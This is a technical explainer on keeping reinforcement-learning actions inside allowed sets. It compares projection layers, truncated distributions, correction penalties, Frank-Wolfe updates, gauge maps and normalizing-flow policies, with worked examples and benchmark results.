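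Using the proposal's density is simpler. Policy-gradient methods multiply the gradient of log π(u|s) by an estimate of how much better than expected the action turned out. Markgraf and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Gros, Zanon and Bemporad that this gives an unbiased gradient for the projected policy, even though u is the proposal and the reward comes from the executed action. SAC can likewise use the proposals' entropy, but part of its entropy bonus then rewards variation outside the allowed set, which may not change what the arm does.

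Another option is to cut off the forbidden part of the distribution instead of moving it to the edge of the allowed set. In *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025) set the density to zero outside this set and divide the rest by Z, the probability that a proposal is allowed. In the one-torque example, this raises the density at 0 from 0.399 to 0.584, and no probability piles up at the ends. The entropy has a closed form for intervals and boxes. For other convex sets, they approximate the entropy using a box inside or around the set.

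An earlier version of this method sampled from the truncated distribution but used the log-density and entropy of the original Gaussian, which can push the policy the wrong way. Suppose the Gaussian has mean 3 and standard deviation 1. After truncation to [−1, 1], the average executed action is 0.63. If an action of 0.9 does better than expected, the update should raise the Gaussian's mean, and the correct gradient of the log-density with respect to that mean is 0.9 − 0.63 = 0.27. The original Gaussian's log-density gives a gradient of 0.9 − 3 = −2.1, so the update lowers the mean instead.

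Projection also makes the Gaussian's entropy a poor measure of how random the projected actions are. Widening a Gaussian from a standard deviation of 1 to 10 raises its entropy from 1.42 to 3.72, but no distribution on [−1, 1] can have an entropy above log 2, or 0.69.

Stolz and colleagues tested both versions on two navigation tasks and a simulated quadrotor, using SAC and PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm. Policies that used the original Gaussian's values mostly failed to learn, except with PPO on the quadrotor with polytope constraints, where they did slightly better than the corrected ones. The experiments compare only versions of truncation, so they don't show whether truncation is better than projection.

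### Safeguarding the environment or the policy

A designer can put the projection in the environment or in the policy. In the first option, which Markgraf and colleagues call safeguarding the environment, the learning algorithm treats the proposal u as the action, and the projection is part of the environment, along with the physics. The critic estimates Q(s, u) for both allowed and forbidden proposals, and the algorithm needs no changes. In the second option, safeguarding the policy, the projection is the last layer of the actor. The critic then estimates Q(s, a) only for executed actions a, and training differentiates through the projection.

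Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether projection is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment. In both cases, the network proposes an action based on the state, projection maps the proposal to an allowed action, and executing that action produces a reward and a new state. The same network therefore behaves identically under both options. Any policy that chooses allowed actions directly also has a counterpart that proposes them, because projection leaves allowed actions unchanged. Any return achievable under one option is therefore achievable under the other. The result concerns the optimal policy, which training on continuous actions rarely finds.

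For some algorithms, the training runs are also identical, given the same initial weights and random numbers. A2C, a policy-gradient algorithm, learns only the value V(s) of each state and evaluates an action from the rewards and state values that follow. Neither calculation takes the action as an input, and both options use the density of the proposal, so every update is the same.

For DDPG and its refinement TD3, whose critics take the action as an input, treating the projection as part of the environment differs from treating it as part of the policy. If it is part of the environment, Q(s, u) is the same for every proposal u that projects to the same action, so a perfect critic would be flat along the normal cone. If it is part of the policy, the projection's Jacobian removes those same directions from the gradient. With perfect critics, the chain rule would make the two gradients equal.

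When the projection belongs to the environment, errors in the learned critic can help. A neural network fitted to limited data may keep some slope where the true function is flat, and this slope can lead the proposal back towards the allowed set. When the projection is part of the policy, its Jacobian has no such errors and always removes these directions from the gradient. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expect aliasing to do more harm in that case. An imperfect critic does not solve the problem, though. In an illustration with a quadrotor in one fixed state, neither option reached the best allowed action after 50 updates.

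### Penalising the size of the correction

The usual remedy when safeguarding the environment is to subtract a penalty w‖u − a‖² from the reward, where w is a weight and u − a is the correction. On the disc with w = 1, the penalty is 0.076 for the proposal (0.3, 0.4) and 0.603 for (0.6, 0.8). This difference trains the critic to give the two proposals different values, and its slope points back towards the disc.

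Unlike a penalty that replaces a hard constraint, this one leaves every executed action allowed whatever the value of w, so a poor choice of w affects only learning. In principle, the penalty doesn't lower the return of the best deterministic policy, because that policy can propose its allowed action directly. But a random policy that works close to the edge of the allowed set is penalized whenever a sample crosses it. Large weights can also lower the return in practice. When Markgraf and colleagues trained TD3 to balance a pendulum, the average return was −11.5 without a penalty and −45.5 with w = 2.

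If the projection is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward can't restore the directions that the Jacobian removes. One solution is to add w‖u − a‖² directly to the actor's loss. In the earlier example, where training stopped at (1, 0), this term pulls the proposal inwards to (0.224, 0). The pull shrinks to zero at the edge, so the proposal doesn't continue to the best action at (0.1, 0). The term also ignores later corrections that the current action will make necessary.

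Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates the discounted sum of present and future penalties after a proposal u. The actor is trained to keep this sum low as well as to raise the return. The second critic's gradient reaches the actor without passing through the projection, and in their illustration it moved the proposal into the interior of the allowed set.

### Frank-Wolfe policy optimisation

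Lin and colleagues avoid differentiating the projection altogether. They project the proposal to get an allowed action a, compute the critic's gradient g there, and find the allowed action c that lies farthest in the direction of g. This is a step from the Frank-Wolfe method, an optimisation algorithm from 1956. The point

a + α(c − a), with α between 0 and 1,

lies on the segment between two allowed actions, so convexity guarantees that it is allowed too. The network then takes one gradient step to bring its proposal closer to this reference action, as in ordinary regression.

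In the example with the proposal (1, 0), a is (0.224, 0) and g points to the left, so c is the point on the opposite side of the disc, (−0.224, 0). With α = 0.05, the reference action is (0.201, 0), just inside the edge. The update pulls the proposal towards the reference action along the direction that the Jacobian had removed.

Lin and colleagues prove that, when the number of states is finite and the policy is stored as a table, the policy never gets worse between iterations and approaches a point where no allowed change would improve it to first order. The proof doesn't cover neural networks.

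The experiments with neural networks used five training runs per method. On the disc-constrained Reacher task, the Frank-Wolfe policy had an average return of −4.8, compared with −7.3 for DDPG with OptLayer and −11.2 for DDPG with a projection left out of the actor's update. On Half Cheetah with its power limit, the returns were 6,513, 1,399 and 2,747, in the same order. Before correction, the Frank-Wolfe policy broke the power limit in 3% of steps, while PPO and SAC did so in more than 75%.

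### What the benchmarks found

The 2023 benchmark by Kasaura and colleagues showed that part of this advantage came from comparison with a weak DDPG baseline. The baseline's critic learns from executed actions, but its actor follows the critic's gradient at the proposed action. The critic has no data on forbidden proposals, so its gradient there can be almost anything. Training the critic on proposed actions instead, which is what safeguarding the environment means, needs no extra components and works much better.

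Kasaura and colleagues compared 13 algorithms based on TD3 and SAC on four simulated robots with various constraints, with ten training runs per combination. The table shows average returns for three of the tasks. The Walker task limits both the joints' total power and a weighted sum of squared torques.

| | Reacher, disc | Half Cheetah, power limit | Walker, two limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, critic trained on executed actions | −4.7 | 6,062 | 856 |
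| TD3, critic trained on proposals | 17.8 | 8,255 | 3,959 |
| The same, with a penalty on violations | 19.7 | 8,475 | 4,102 |
| Frank-Wolfe with TD3's refinements | 19.7 | 6,213 | 3,408 |
| SAC, critic trained on proposals, with a penalty | 19.5 | 9,973 | 4,127 |

The Frank-Wolfe method performed best in the TD3 group on most of the Reacher tasks, but not on the other robots. Its running time grew much longer as batch size increased. Differentiable projection layers were so slow that Kasaura and colleagues ran them on the larger robots only with small batches. These layers did not clearly outperform TD3 with proposals and a penalty. Kasaura and colleagues recommended SAC with a critic trained on proposals as a first choice.

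They also tested α-projection, which performed about as well as the differentiable layers and took much less time. It avoids the worst aliasing at corners. With the centre of the box as its interior point, it sends (2, 3) to (0.67, 1) and (3, 3) to (1, 1). It still sends all forbidden proposals on the same ray from the centre to one point, and on the disc it is identical to closest-point projection.

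Markgraf and colleagues later repeated the main comparison on tasks where the allowed actions depend on the state: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point robot around obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They trained TD3 seven times per setting and tried four weights for each remedy. The table gives average returns, and results with a remedy use the best of the four weights.

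| | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Navigation | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment safeguarded | −11.5 | −49.4 | −34.2 | −16.1 |
| Policy safeguarded | −10.5 | −66.3 | −51.3 | −26.5 |
| Environment, penalty in the reward | −13.2 | −42.8 | −32.7 | −18.7 |
| Policy, penalty in the actor's loss | −8.1 | −49.3 | −26.1 | −13.6 |
| Policy, second critic | −7.5 | −44.3 | −31.0 | −12.6 |

Without remedies, safeguarding the environment worked clearly better than safeguarding the policy on three tasks and slightly worse on the pendulum. This fits the prediction that aliasing does more harm when the safeguard is inside the policy, where several training runs failed to converge. With remedies, the order mostly reversed. In statistical tests, at least one of the two remedies for the safeguarded policy always matched or beat the safeguarded environment with a penalty. However, the returns vary a lot,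 with standard deviations of about 20 on the navigation task, and picking the best of four weights gives the remedies an advantage over the plain versions.

The right remedy depends on the task. The second critic did better in the balancing and building tasks, where safety and performance largely agree. In the navigation task, the shortest route passes close to the obstacles and the best allowed action is often on the edge of the set, so a penalty that applies only outside the set is enough. But a penalty can also make things worse there. With A2C, a penalty weight of 1 lowered the return from −19.5 to −50.2 and raised corrections per episode from 57 to 100.

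Training with a safeguarded policy also took 3.6 to 12.5 times as long, because a general-purpose solver computed the projection and its derivatives. Markgraf and colleagues expect newer layers such as Πnet to reduce this training time. Until then, safeguarding the environment is the sensible starting point for most projects, since it takes little compute and leaves the algorithm unchanged.

### Soft-Radial Projection

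The remedies so far leave the projection as it is and change how the network learns. Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, replace it with a map that never sends two proposals to the same action. It needs an anchor u₀ in the interior of a convex set. A forbidden proposal u is first moved along the straight line towards u₀ until it reaches the boundary at q(u), while an allowed proposal stays put, so that q(u) = u. The layer then returns

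p(u) = u₀ + k(‖u − u₀‖²)(q(u) − u₀),

where k is a factor that increases with distance and stays below 1. The result is always strictly inside the set. Schneider and Kuhn prove that p is one-to-one, reaches every interior point, and has an invertible Jacobian wherever it is differentiable, which is almost everywhere.

One of their choices for k is k(d²) = ε + (1 − ε)d²/(d² + λ). On the disc, with the anchor at the centre, ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, the proposal (0.3, 0.4) becomes (0.114, 0.152) and (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.128, 0.171). The two executed actions now differ, and the radial part of the gradient is no longer zero.

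Slightly lengthening a proposal of length 1 lengthens the action by only 0.018 times as much, and at length 5 the factor is about 0.0002. The policy therefore still learns slowly in the radial direction when its proposals are far outside the set.

The map also never reaches the boundary, where the best action often lies. If the network's outputs have length at most 1, the executed action in this example is at most 0.214 long, about 4% short of the edge. The map changes even proposals that were already allowed, turning (0.1, 0.1) into (0.036, 0.036), so a designer can't add it to a finished policy, as they could with an ordinary projection, and has to train the network with the layer in place.

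Schneider and Kuhn tested the layer on two planning problems, with five training runs each. In one, the policy divided a portfolio among 11 assets, with at most 25% in each. Their layer achieved a Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, of 0.70, compared with 0.44 for closest-point projection. RAYEN scored 0.60. It moves forbidden outputs along a ray to the boundary, so it still aliases them. Their layer took 0.76 ms per decision and closest-point projection took 5.8 ms.

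In the other problem, distributing vehicles over 150 zones, the policy served 84% of demand with the layer and 72% with closest-point projection. But RAYEN and HardNet also reached 84%, so completely removing aliasing gave no advantage over those methods.

Neither experiment involved reinforcement learning, where the policy also has to explore and the critic is still learning. The method also works best when the allowed set is fixed or only changes scale, as it did in the vehicle problem. If the set C(s) changes shape with the state, the layer may need a new anchor and a new distance to the boundary at every step.

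## Invertible maps built by hand from the constraint

Soft-Radial Projection belongs to a family of methods in which a designer who knows the shape of the allowed set writes a formula that sends every latent action to a different allowed action. The map needs no training and often no solver. Because the map is invertible, the policy keeps an exact density. Finding a formula that fits the whole set is hard, especially when several constraints apply at once.

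### A squash into the disc

A *squashing function* is an invertible map from the whole space into a bounded set. Tanh does this for intervals and boxes. For a disc of radius r, one can apply tanh to the length of the latent action z and keep its direction:

a = r tanh(‖z‖) z/‖z‖,

with a = 0 at z = 0. Every latent action lands inside the disc, and each point inside the disc comes from exactly one latent action. In the Reacher task r = 0.2236, so the latent action (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, becomes an action of length 0.2236 × 0.762 = 0.170, namely (0.102, 0.136).

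The determinant follows from comparing areas. Take a small patch at distance ρ = ‖z‖ from the centre, with width dρ along the radius and ρ dθ across it, where θ is the angle. The map turns these widths into r(1 − tanh²ρ) dρ and r tanh(ρ) dθ. Dividing the new area by the old one gives

r² (1 − tanh²ρ) tanh(ρ)/ρ.

At ρ = 1 this is 0.05 × 0.420 × 0.762 ≈ 0.016. A standard two-dimensional Gaussian has density 0.0965 there, so the executed action has density 0.0965/0.016, or about 6.0, compared with 3.2 at the centre. A policy that spread its actions evenly over the disc would have density 6.4 everywhere.

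### One map per constraint

Rietz and colleagues extend this idea to several constraints. In their *constrained normalizing flow policy*, a network outputs a Gaussian, and a sample from it passes through one squashing function per constraint, each of which can depend on the state. The change-of-variables formula gives the density of the final action. The designer writes these functions by hand and training adjusts only the Gaussian, whereas most flow policies learn the functions. Rietz and colleagues give functions for boxes, spheres and ellipsoids, and they assume that each constraint on its own allows a convex set of actions.

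They tested the policy on a point that moves around a rectangular room towards a target, with a rectangular obstacle in the middle. The point's battery loses 1% per step and must stay above 20%, and each side of the room has a charging station. The policy observes five numbers (the point's position, the battery level and the target's position) and chooses a two-dimensional step. The reward is the negative distance to the target, plus a bonus of 10 for reaching it.

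The obstacle map squashes steps into a rectangle, which shrinks when the point is near a wall or the obstacle. The battery map squashes them into a circle. With a full battery, the circle is large and centred on zero. As the battery drains, the circle shrinks and shifts towards the nearest charging station, so the steps move the point there.

These maps impose more than the two constraints. At a battery level of 60%, no single step can break the 20% limit, so a shrinking circle rules out steps that are still legal. The shrinking circle is the designer's plan for getting to a charger in time. The rectangle also leaves out some collision-free steps near a corner of the obstacle, because those steps form an L-shape that no rectangle inside it can fully cover.

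Rietz and colleagues compared their policy with three versions of SAC: one that ignored the constraints, one that lost 100 points of reward for each step with a violation, and one with Lagrange multipliers. The flow policy learned the task within a few episodes, as fast as the unconstrained version. The penalised version became so cautious that it never performed well, and the Lagrangian version came close to the best return only at the end of training. Both the penalised and Lagrangian versions often broke the constraints early in training.

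Rietz and colleagues describe the flow policy's constraint satisfaction during training as "quasi-perfect", and elsewhere as perfect. Their evidence is a plotted curve, with no count of violations. The test is also very small, with one environment, two action coordinates and three training runs per method. The flow policy was given the constraints as formulas, while the three baselines had to learn them from rewards or costs. A projection layer could have used the same formulas, but the comparison doesn't include one. The experiment therefore supports building known constraints into the policy instead of the reward, but it doesn't show whether an invertible map does this better than a projection.

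### Why a chain of maps can miss the intersection

Rietz and colleagues write that the final distribution covers only actions that satisfy every constraint, but this isn't true in general. Suppose one constraint requires a one-dimensional action to lie in [0.8, 2] and another requires it to lie in [0, 1], so actions in [0.8, 1] satisfy both. Let σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) be the sigmoid function, which maps the real line onto (0, 1). The first map is 0.8 + 1.2σ(z), whose values fill the interval from 0.8 to 2. The second map applies σ to the result. Since σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69 and σ(2) ≈ 0.88, the executed actions fill the interval from 0.69 to 0.88, and those below 0.8 violate the first constraint.

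Actions between 0.69 and 0.8 break the first constraint. If the outputs are spread evenly over their interval, accuracy is 42%. Coverage is 40%, because the policy cannot produce the allowed actions between 0.88 and 1.

The opposite order is worse. Squashing into [0, 1] first and then applying 0.8 + 1.2σ gives actions between 1.4 and 1.68. These all exceed 1, so the policy breaks the [0, 1] constraint on every step, even though some actions would satisfy both constraints.

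This happens because a squashing function moves all its inputs, whereas a projection leaves allowed actions unchanged. The second map in the chain takes 0.8 to 0.69 even though 0.8 was already allowed, so only the last map's constraint is certain to hold.

A chain works if the earlier constraint's set is convex and the later map only moves actions in a straight line towards a point in that set. The squash into the Reacher disc moves actions this way. Even then, the chain loses coverage. Applying that squash twice, as if the specification listed the same limit twice, gives actions of length at most 0.2236 × tanh(0.2236) = 0.049. These actions are all legal, but they cover less than 5% of the disc.

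### The order of maps as a priority

Rietz and colleagues note that the order of the maps matters, and they use it to rank the constraints. The map for the least important constraint comes first and the one for the most important comes last. If no action satisfies two of the constraints at once, the policy still satisfies the more important one. In the navigation test, the obstacle map came last, so avoiding collisions took priority over keeping the battery charged. Assuming the rectangle was correct, any remaining violations must have involved the battery.

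This behaviour is useful when the allowed set is empty, a case that many projection layers handle badly. It is a crude kind of priority, though, because the chain can break the lower-ranked constraint even when the constraints don't conflict, as in the example with [0.8, 2] and [0, 1]. Someone who ranks safety above battery life would normally want to give up battery life only when the two conflict. The chain could also break human preferences placed early in it, even without a conflict.

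The remedy is to work out the intersection first and use a single map onto it. In the one-dimensional example, 0.8 + 0.2σ(z) produces exactly the actions strictly between 0.8 and 1. If the intersection is empty, the designer finds out before building the map and can choose explicitly which constraint to relax.

### One box for two kinds of limit

Intervals are the easiest case, because two overlapping intervals always intersect in another interval. Liao, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing*, use this for robot joints with two limits each. The position command must stay within a fixed range, and it may change by at most δ per step. Let p be the previous command and u the latent action for that joint. The new command is

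a = p + R u/√(1 + u²),

where R is the room available in the direction of movement. For an upward movement, R is the smaller of δ and the distance to the upper limit, and for a downward movement it is the smaller of δ and the distance to the lower limit. If p = 0.7, δ = 0.5 and the range is −1 to 1, the allowed interval runs from 0.2 to 1. A latent action of 1 then gives 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.707 = 0.91, and −1 gives 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.707 = 0.35.

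Each joint's command depends only on its own latent action, so the Jacobian is diagonal with entries R/(1 + u²)^(3/2), and the log-determinant is the sum of their logarithms. The policy needs the previous command as part of its state because the allowed interval moves with that command.

Liao and colleagues chose u/√(1 + u²) over tanh because its slope shrinks more slowly as |u| grows. At u = 5 its slope is 0.0075, about 40 times that of tanh (0.00018), so a policy can still learn to correct latent actions that have drifted far from zero. Liao and colleagues also add a penalty on ‖u‖² to stop latent actions from drifting.

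They tested the map on four simulated robots, with five training runs each. The table gives average returns with SAC. Clipping projects each joint's command onto the same interval. The ball method, from Kasaura and colleagues' benchmark, squashes the commands into a ball whose radius is the smallest δ of any joint.

| | Ant | Humanoid | Half Cheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One interval per joint, slower squash | 3,112 | 5,620 | 4,290 | 2,610 |
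| One interval per joint, tanh | 2,719 | 4,868 | 4,205 | 2,334 |
| Clipping | 1,998 | 5,204 | 3,796 | 2,319 |
| Ball | 1,448 | 2,742 | 1,432 | 2,195 |

The ball does badly because it covers very little of the allowed set. Ant has eight joints, four with δ = 0.2 and four with δ = 0.5. Every action in the ball is allowed, but away from the position limits, a ball of radius 0.2 covers only 0.04% of the box's volume.

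The advantage over tanh is less certain. On Ant and Half Cheetah, the standard deviation of the new method's returns is around 700, larger than its lead over tanh. Its lead on Humanoid is clearer.

In a more detailed simulation of a Unitree H1 humanoid on rough ground, the robot fell in 49% of test episodes with the new map, compared with 59% with tanh and 70% with clipping. All three methods kept every joint within its rate limit.

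### The gauge map

Most intersections aren't boxes. The disc together with a linear rule, for example, is a disc with a piece cut off. The *gauge map* handles such shapes with one formula, provided the set is convex. It relies on the *gauge function* of a set Q, which measures how much Q has to grow or shrink for a point v to lie on its edge:

γ(v) = the smallest λ ≥ 0 for which v lies in λQ.

Here λQ is the set Q scaled by λ about the origin, which must be inside Q. The gauge is 0 at the origin, 1 on the boundary and 0.5 halfway out in any direction. For a disc of radius r it is ‖v‖/r. If linear inequalities Fᵢᵀv ≤ gᵢ define the set, v lies in λQ exactly when Fᵢᵀv ≤ λgᵢ for every i, and so

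γ(v) = maxᵢ Fᵢᵀv/gᵢ.

To map the unit ball onto Q, keep the direction of v and require the result to be as far out in Q, relative to the boundary, as v is in the ball. The result is tv for some t > 0, with γ(tv) = ‖v‖. Scaling a point by t scales its gauge by t, so tγ(v) = ‖v‖, and the map is

G(v) = (‖v‖/γ(v)) v, with G(0) = 0.

The map is invertible because it scales distances along each ray from the origin by a constant factor. For the disc, γ(v) = ‖v‖/r and G(v) = rv. Squashing z into the unit disc with tanh and then applying G gives the formula a = r tanh(‖z‖) z/‖z‖ again.

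The two linear rules used earlier to test projection layers provide a polygon. They were a₁ + 0.5a₂ ≤ 0.2 and a₂ ≤ 0.1, with torques between −1 and 1. The gauge is

γ(a) = max{(a₁ + 0.5a₂)/0.2, a₂/0.1, −a₁, −a₂},

since the two remaining torque limits never matter. For the latent action v = (0.6, 0.4), the first two terms are both 4 and the others are negative, so γ(v) = 4. The length of v is 0.721, and G(v) = (0.721/4) × (0.6, 0.4) = (0.108, 0.072). This action is 72% of the way from the origin to the corner (0.15, 0.1). Closest-point projection of (0.6, 0.4) returns the corner itself.

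The opposite part of the polygon has much more room. For v = (−0.4, −0.3), which has length 0.5, the largest term is −a₁ = 0.4. The map multiplies v by 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 and returns (−0.5, −0.375), which is halfway to the edge.

The density is easy to track because the factor t = ‖v‖/γ(v) depends only on direction, so with m action coordinates the Jacobian determinant is tᵐ. This is 0.180² = 0.033 for the first latent action and 1.25² = 1.56 for the second.

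The gauge map also makes convex constraints easy to combine. A point lies in λ times the intersection of two convex sets exactly when it lies in λ times each of them, so the gauge of the intersection is the larger of the two gauges. Each new constraint adds a term to the maximum, and the order of the terms makes no difference.

Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, used the map to control the frequency of a simulated power grid with three generators, three controllable sources such as batteries, and three loads. They started from the square instead of the round ball, which suits a network whose outputs each range from −1 to 1. The formula is the same except that the largest coordinate replaces the length. The allowed set contained the power adjustments that would keep the grid within its limits at the next step under any disturbance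 of bounded size.

In the training run that Tabas and Zhang plot, the generators' angle deviations stayed below the limit of 0.1 radians from the first episode. A policy trained with penalties exceeded the limit early in training, later stayed within it, and then exceeded it again in testing. The learned policy was also cheaper to run than the linear controller they used to compute the safe region. These results assume a linear model of the grid and a correct bound on the disturbances.

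### Finding a centre

The gauge map is defined relative to a point inside the allowed set. If the origin is not inside, the designer picks an interior point c, maps into the shifted set of differences a − c, where a is in the allowed set, and adds c back. According to *Model Selection with Low Complexity Priors* (2013), the gauge is finite everywhere and grows without limit in every direction only if the set is closed and bounded with the origin in its interior. If the origin lies on the edge, the gauge is infinite in some directions. If the set is unbounded, the gauge can be zero in some directions, and the map would divide by zero.

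An equality constraint leaves the set with no interior, so the designer must first remove a coordinate. In the bike-sharing task, four allocations determine the fifth, and 30 bikes per station is a natural centre. The ray from that centre towards (50, 40, 30, 20, 10) leaves the allowed set at (35, 32.5, 30, 27.5, 25), where the first station reaches its limit.

An interior point may have to change with the state. In the power grid, the linear controller supplied one, because its action was strictly inside the allowed set whenever the state was strictly inside the safe region. *Safe and Efficient Model Predictive Control Using Neural Networks* (Tabas and Zhang, 2022) describes a more general method. A linear program finds the action that minimises the largest constraint violation s, and if s is negative, that action is strictly inside the allowed set. To avoid solving this program at every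 step, they store an approximate solution as a function of the state. For their test system, which had three state variables, a single linear formula with a constant term was enough.

An interior point close to the boundary makes a poor anchor. If the allowed set is [0, 1] and c = 0.01, half of the latent interval [−1, 1] maps into the bottom 1% of the allowed set. For their layer, Schneider and Kuhn recommend an anchor with as much room around it as possible, such as the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the set.

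### Crowding in long, thin sets

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (Richter, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) generalises the gauge map to any pair of bounded convex sets with interior points, and examines a problem that remains even with a good centre. If the allowed set is long and thin, most rays from the centre hit one of the long sides. For example, if latent actions are spread evenly over the unit disc and mapped to a rectangle 60 times as long as it is wide, only about 1.2% of them land more than halfway from the centre to either end. A policy that explores at random would hardly ever try those actions.

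Their solution is to stretch the direction of each ray before measuring the distance to the boundary. In the rectangle, multiplying the long coordinate by 60 raises the share in the outer half from 1.2% to about 47%. The map stays invertible because an invertible matrix sends different rays to different rays. For other shapes, they fit an ellipsoid to each set and use the matrix that turns one ellipsoid into the other. They also give an exact method for two dimensions, which matches the areas of the two sets angle by angle.

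They applied the map to a simulated eight-joint arm that plays table tennis. The policy chooses a target for a motion planner, and the map ensures that the planner can reach the target within the arm's limits. The arm learned from less experience and performed better than with the other combinations of learning and planning they tested. The set of reachable targets had no explicit formula, so finding its boundary along a ray meant solving a convex optimisation problem at each step, which removes some of the speed advantage over projection. The policy also had to learn to avoid obstacles, because building obstacle avoidance into the set would have made it non-convex.

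Richter and colleagues note that the map guarantees a feasible target only for the current step. Whether a feasible target exists at the next step depends on how the designer sets up the planning problem.

### Sets that aren't convex, and the edge of the set

Convexity is sufficient for the gauge map but not necessary. The construction works for any bounded set in which every ray from the centre crosses the boundary exactly once, such as a five-pointed star. The gauge function of such a set is still continuous, as *Power Series in Several Complex Variables* (2016) shows. *Gauge Flow Matching* (Li, Liang and Chen, 2026) extends gauge maps in generative models to star-shaped sets. More complicated shapes need a known way to deform a ball into the set.

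Some sets have no such deformation. The motor that stalls at low torque has two separate allowed intervals, and no continuous map can turn one ball into two pieces. A ring of allowed actions around a forbidden centre has no such deformation either, because of the hole. For the motor, the policy could first choose an interval and then apply a separate map within it, but that choice is discrete and so needs a different kind of training.

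In exact arithmetic, a map that starts with tanh never quite reaches the boundary of the set, a drawback it shares with Soft-Radial Projection. In single precision, however, tanh(x) rounds to exactly 1 once x is above about 9. The action is then on the boundary, where a further rounding error can push it outside the set, and the log-determinant contains the logarithm of zero. Limiting the latent action and shrinking the set very slightly prevents both problems.

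The gauge map also has kinks at its centre and along the rays that lead to corners. A random latent action almost never falls exactly on a kink, so the density formula still holds, but the gradient jumps across each kink.

### Whether the policy is interpretable

Rietz and colleagues present interpretability as a main advantage of their policy. Each map has a stated purpose, and an engineer can plot the distribution of actions before and after it. A map that is too permissive would show up in such a plot.

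Whether this makes the policy interpretable depends on what "interpretable" means. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) uses two notions from a 2016 paper by Lipton. A model is decomposable if its parts are understandable on their own, and simulatable if a person can predict its output from its input. The chain of maps is largely decomposable, but it is much less simulatable because a neural network still produces the Gaussian at the start. A person can see from the maps why the point didn't step into the wall, but not why it went left instead of right. Rietz and colleagues acknowledge that the initial distribution comes from a black box, and they didn't test whether people understand or predict the policy better.

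The plots can also be misleading. In the example with [0.8, 2] and [0, 1], every action in the plot after the first map satisfies the first constraint, but some of the executed actions violate it. An engineer has to check the final distribution against every constraint, and that check is possible for any policy whose constraints are written as formulas.

A gauge map onto the whole intersection has no separate step for each constraint, but the largest term in the gauge identifies the constraint that limits the action in its current direction. For the action (−0.5, −0.375) in the polygon, that constraint is the lower limit on the first torque. An engineer could log this term at every step to see which limits shape the policy's behaviour and which never matter.

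## Normalizing flows trained to cover the allowed actions

A hand-built map needs a formula that fits the allowed set. When no convenient formula exists, a designer can train a normalizing flow to map a simple region, such as a square, approximately onto the set. The trained map is still invertible, but some of its outputs break the constraint, which lowers accuracy, and it misses some allowed actions, which lowers coverage.

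FlowPG (Brahmanage et al., 2023) first trains a normalizing flow on examples of allowed actions, without any reward, to learn the shape of the allowed set. It then freezes the flow's weights and trains an ordinary DDPG policy network to output a latent action, which the flow turns into a proposed action.

### Coupling layers

The flow in FlowPG is a stack of six *coupling layers*, a design known as RealNVP. Each layer splits its input z into two parts, z₁ and z₂. It leaves z₁ alone, then shifts and rescales z₂ by amounts that depend on z₁ and the state s:

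x₁ = z₁,
x₂ = (z₂ − t(z₁, s)) · exp(−k(z₁, s)).

Here t and k are neural networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, and the multiplication is coordinate by coordinate. If z = (0.5, 0.8), t = 0.2 and k = 1, the layer returns x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.6 × 0.368 = 0.221.

The layer is easy to invert because it leaves z₁ unchanged, so x₁ = z₁. We can recompute t and k from x₁ and then solve for z₂ = x₂ exp(k) + t, which gives 0.8 again. The networks t and k don't have to be invertible, so they can be as complicated as the allowed set requires.

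The density is easy to compute too. Since x₁ doesn't depend on z₂, the Jacobian is triangular, and its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries. The log-determinant is therefore minus the sum of the entries of k, or −1 in the example. Each layer changes only part of the action, so successive layers change different coordinates. Because t and k also take the state as input, a single flow can represent a different allowed set in each state.

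### A smoothed uniform distribution

Training the flow maximises the log-likelihood of the example actions. The inverse flow maps each example to a latent point, and the change-of-variables formula gives the example's density.

Most flows start from a Gaussian, and Brahmanage and colleagues tried this first. Their flow mapped the dense middle of the Gaussian to allowed actions, but often mapped points several standard deviations out to forbidden ones. Random samples rarely come from that far out, so these errors barely affect the likelihood. But a DDPG policy outputs the latent action with the highest critic value, even if that action is very unlikely under the Gaussian, so the violation rate was high.

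A uniform distribution over the square from −1 to 1 avoids this because it has no low-density tails. A tanh at the end of the policy network keeps every latent action inside the square. But the density is zero outside the square, so if the inverse flow sends an example action there, its log-likelihood is minus infinity and there is no gradient to move it back inside.

FlowPG softens the edge by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.01. The density in each coordinate becomes

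p(z) = ½ [Φ((1 − z)/σ) − Φ((−1 − z)/σ)],

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. (The paper omits the ½, which makes no difference to training.) This density is 0.5 across almost the whole interval, 0.25 at z = 1 and 0.011 at z = 1.02.

### Finding examples of allowed actions

Training needs many examples spread evenly over the allowed set. Drawing actions at random and keeping the allowed ones is wasteful, since only 4.70% are allowed on Half Cheetah and even fewer on Reacher. Brahmanage and colleagues instead use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the action as the position of a particle and simulates its movement. They set the particle's potential energy to zero inside the allowed set and to infinity outside, so it moves freely within the set and can't leave. Every sample on these two tasks was allowed, and generating a million took at most five minutes.

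Neither method found a single valid allocation for the bike-sharing task in a practical time. Only 23,751 whole-number allocations give five stations a total of 150 bikes with at most 35 each, which is about one in 3.3 million of the allocations that give each station between 0 and 150 bikes. For this task, each station's number is written in six binary digits, and the constraints are compiled into a *probabilistic sentential decision diagram*. This is a graph, here with only 802 nodes, that encodes every combination of digits that satisfies the constraints. A random walk down the graph always ends at a valid allocation, and suitable branch probabilities make all valid allocations equally likely.

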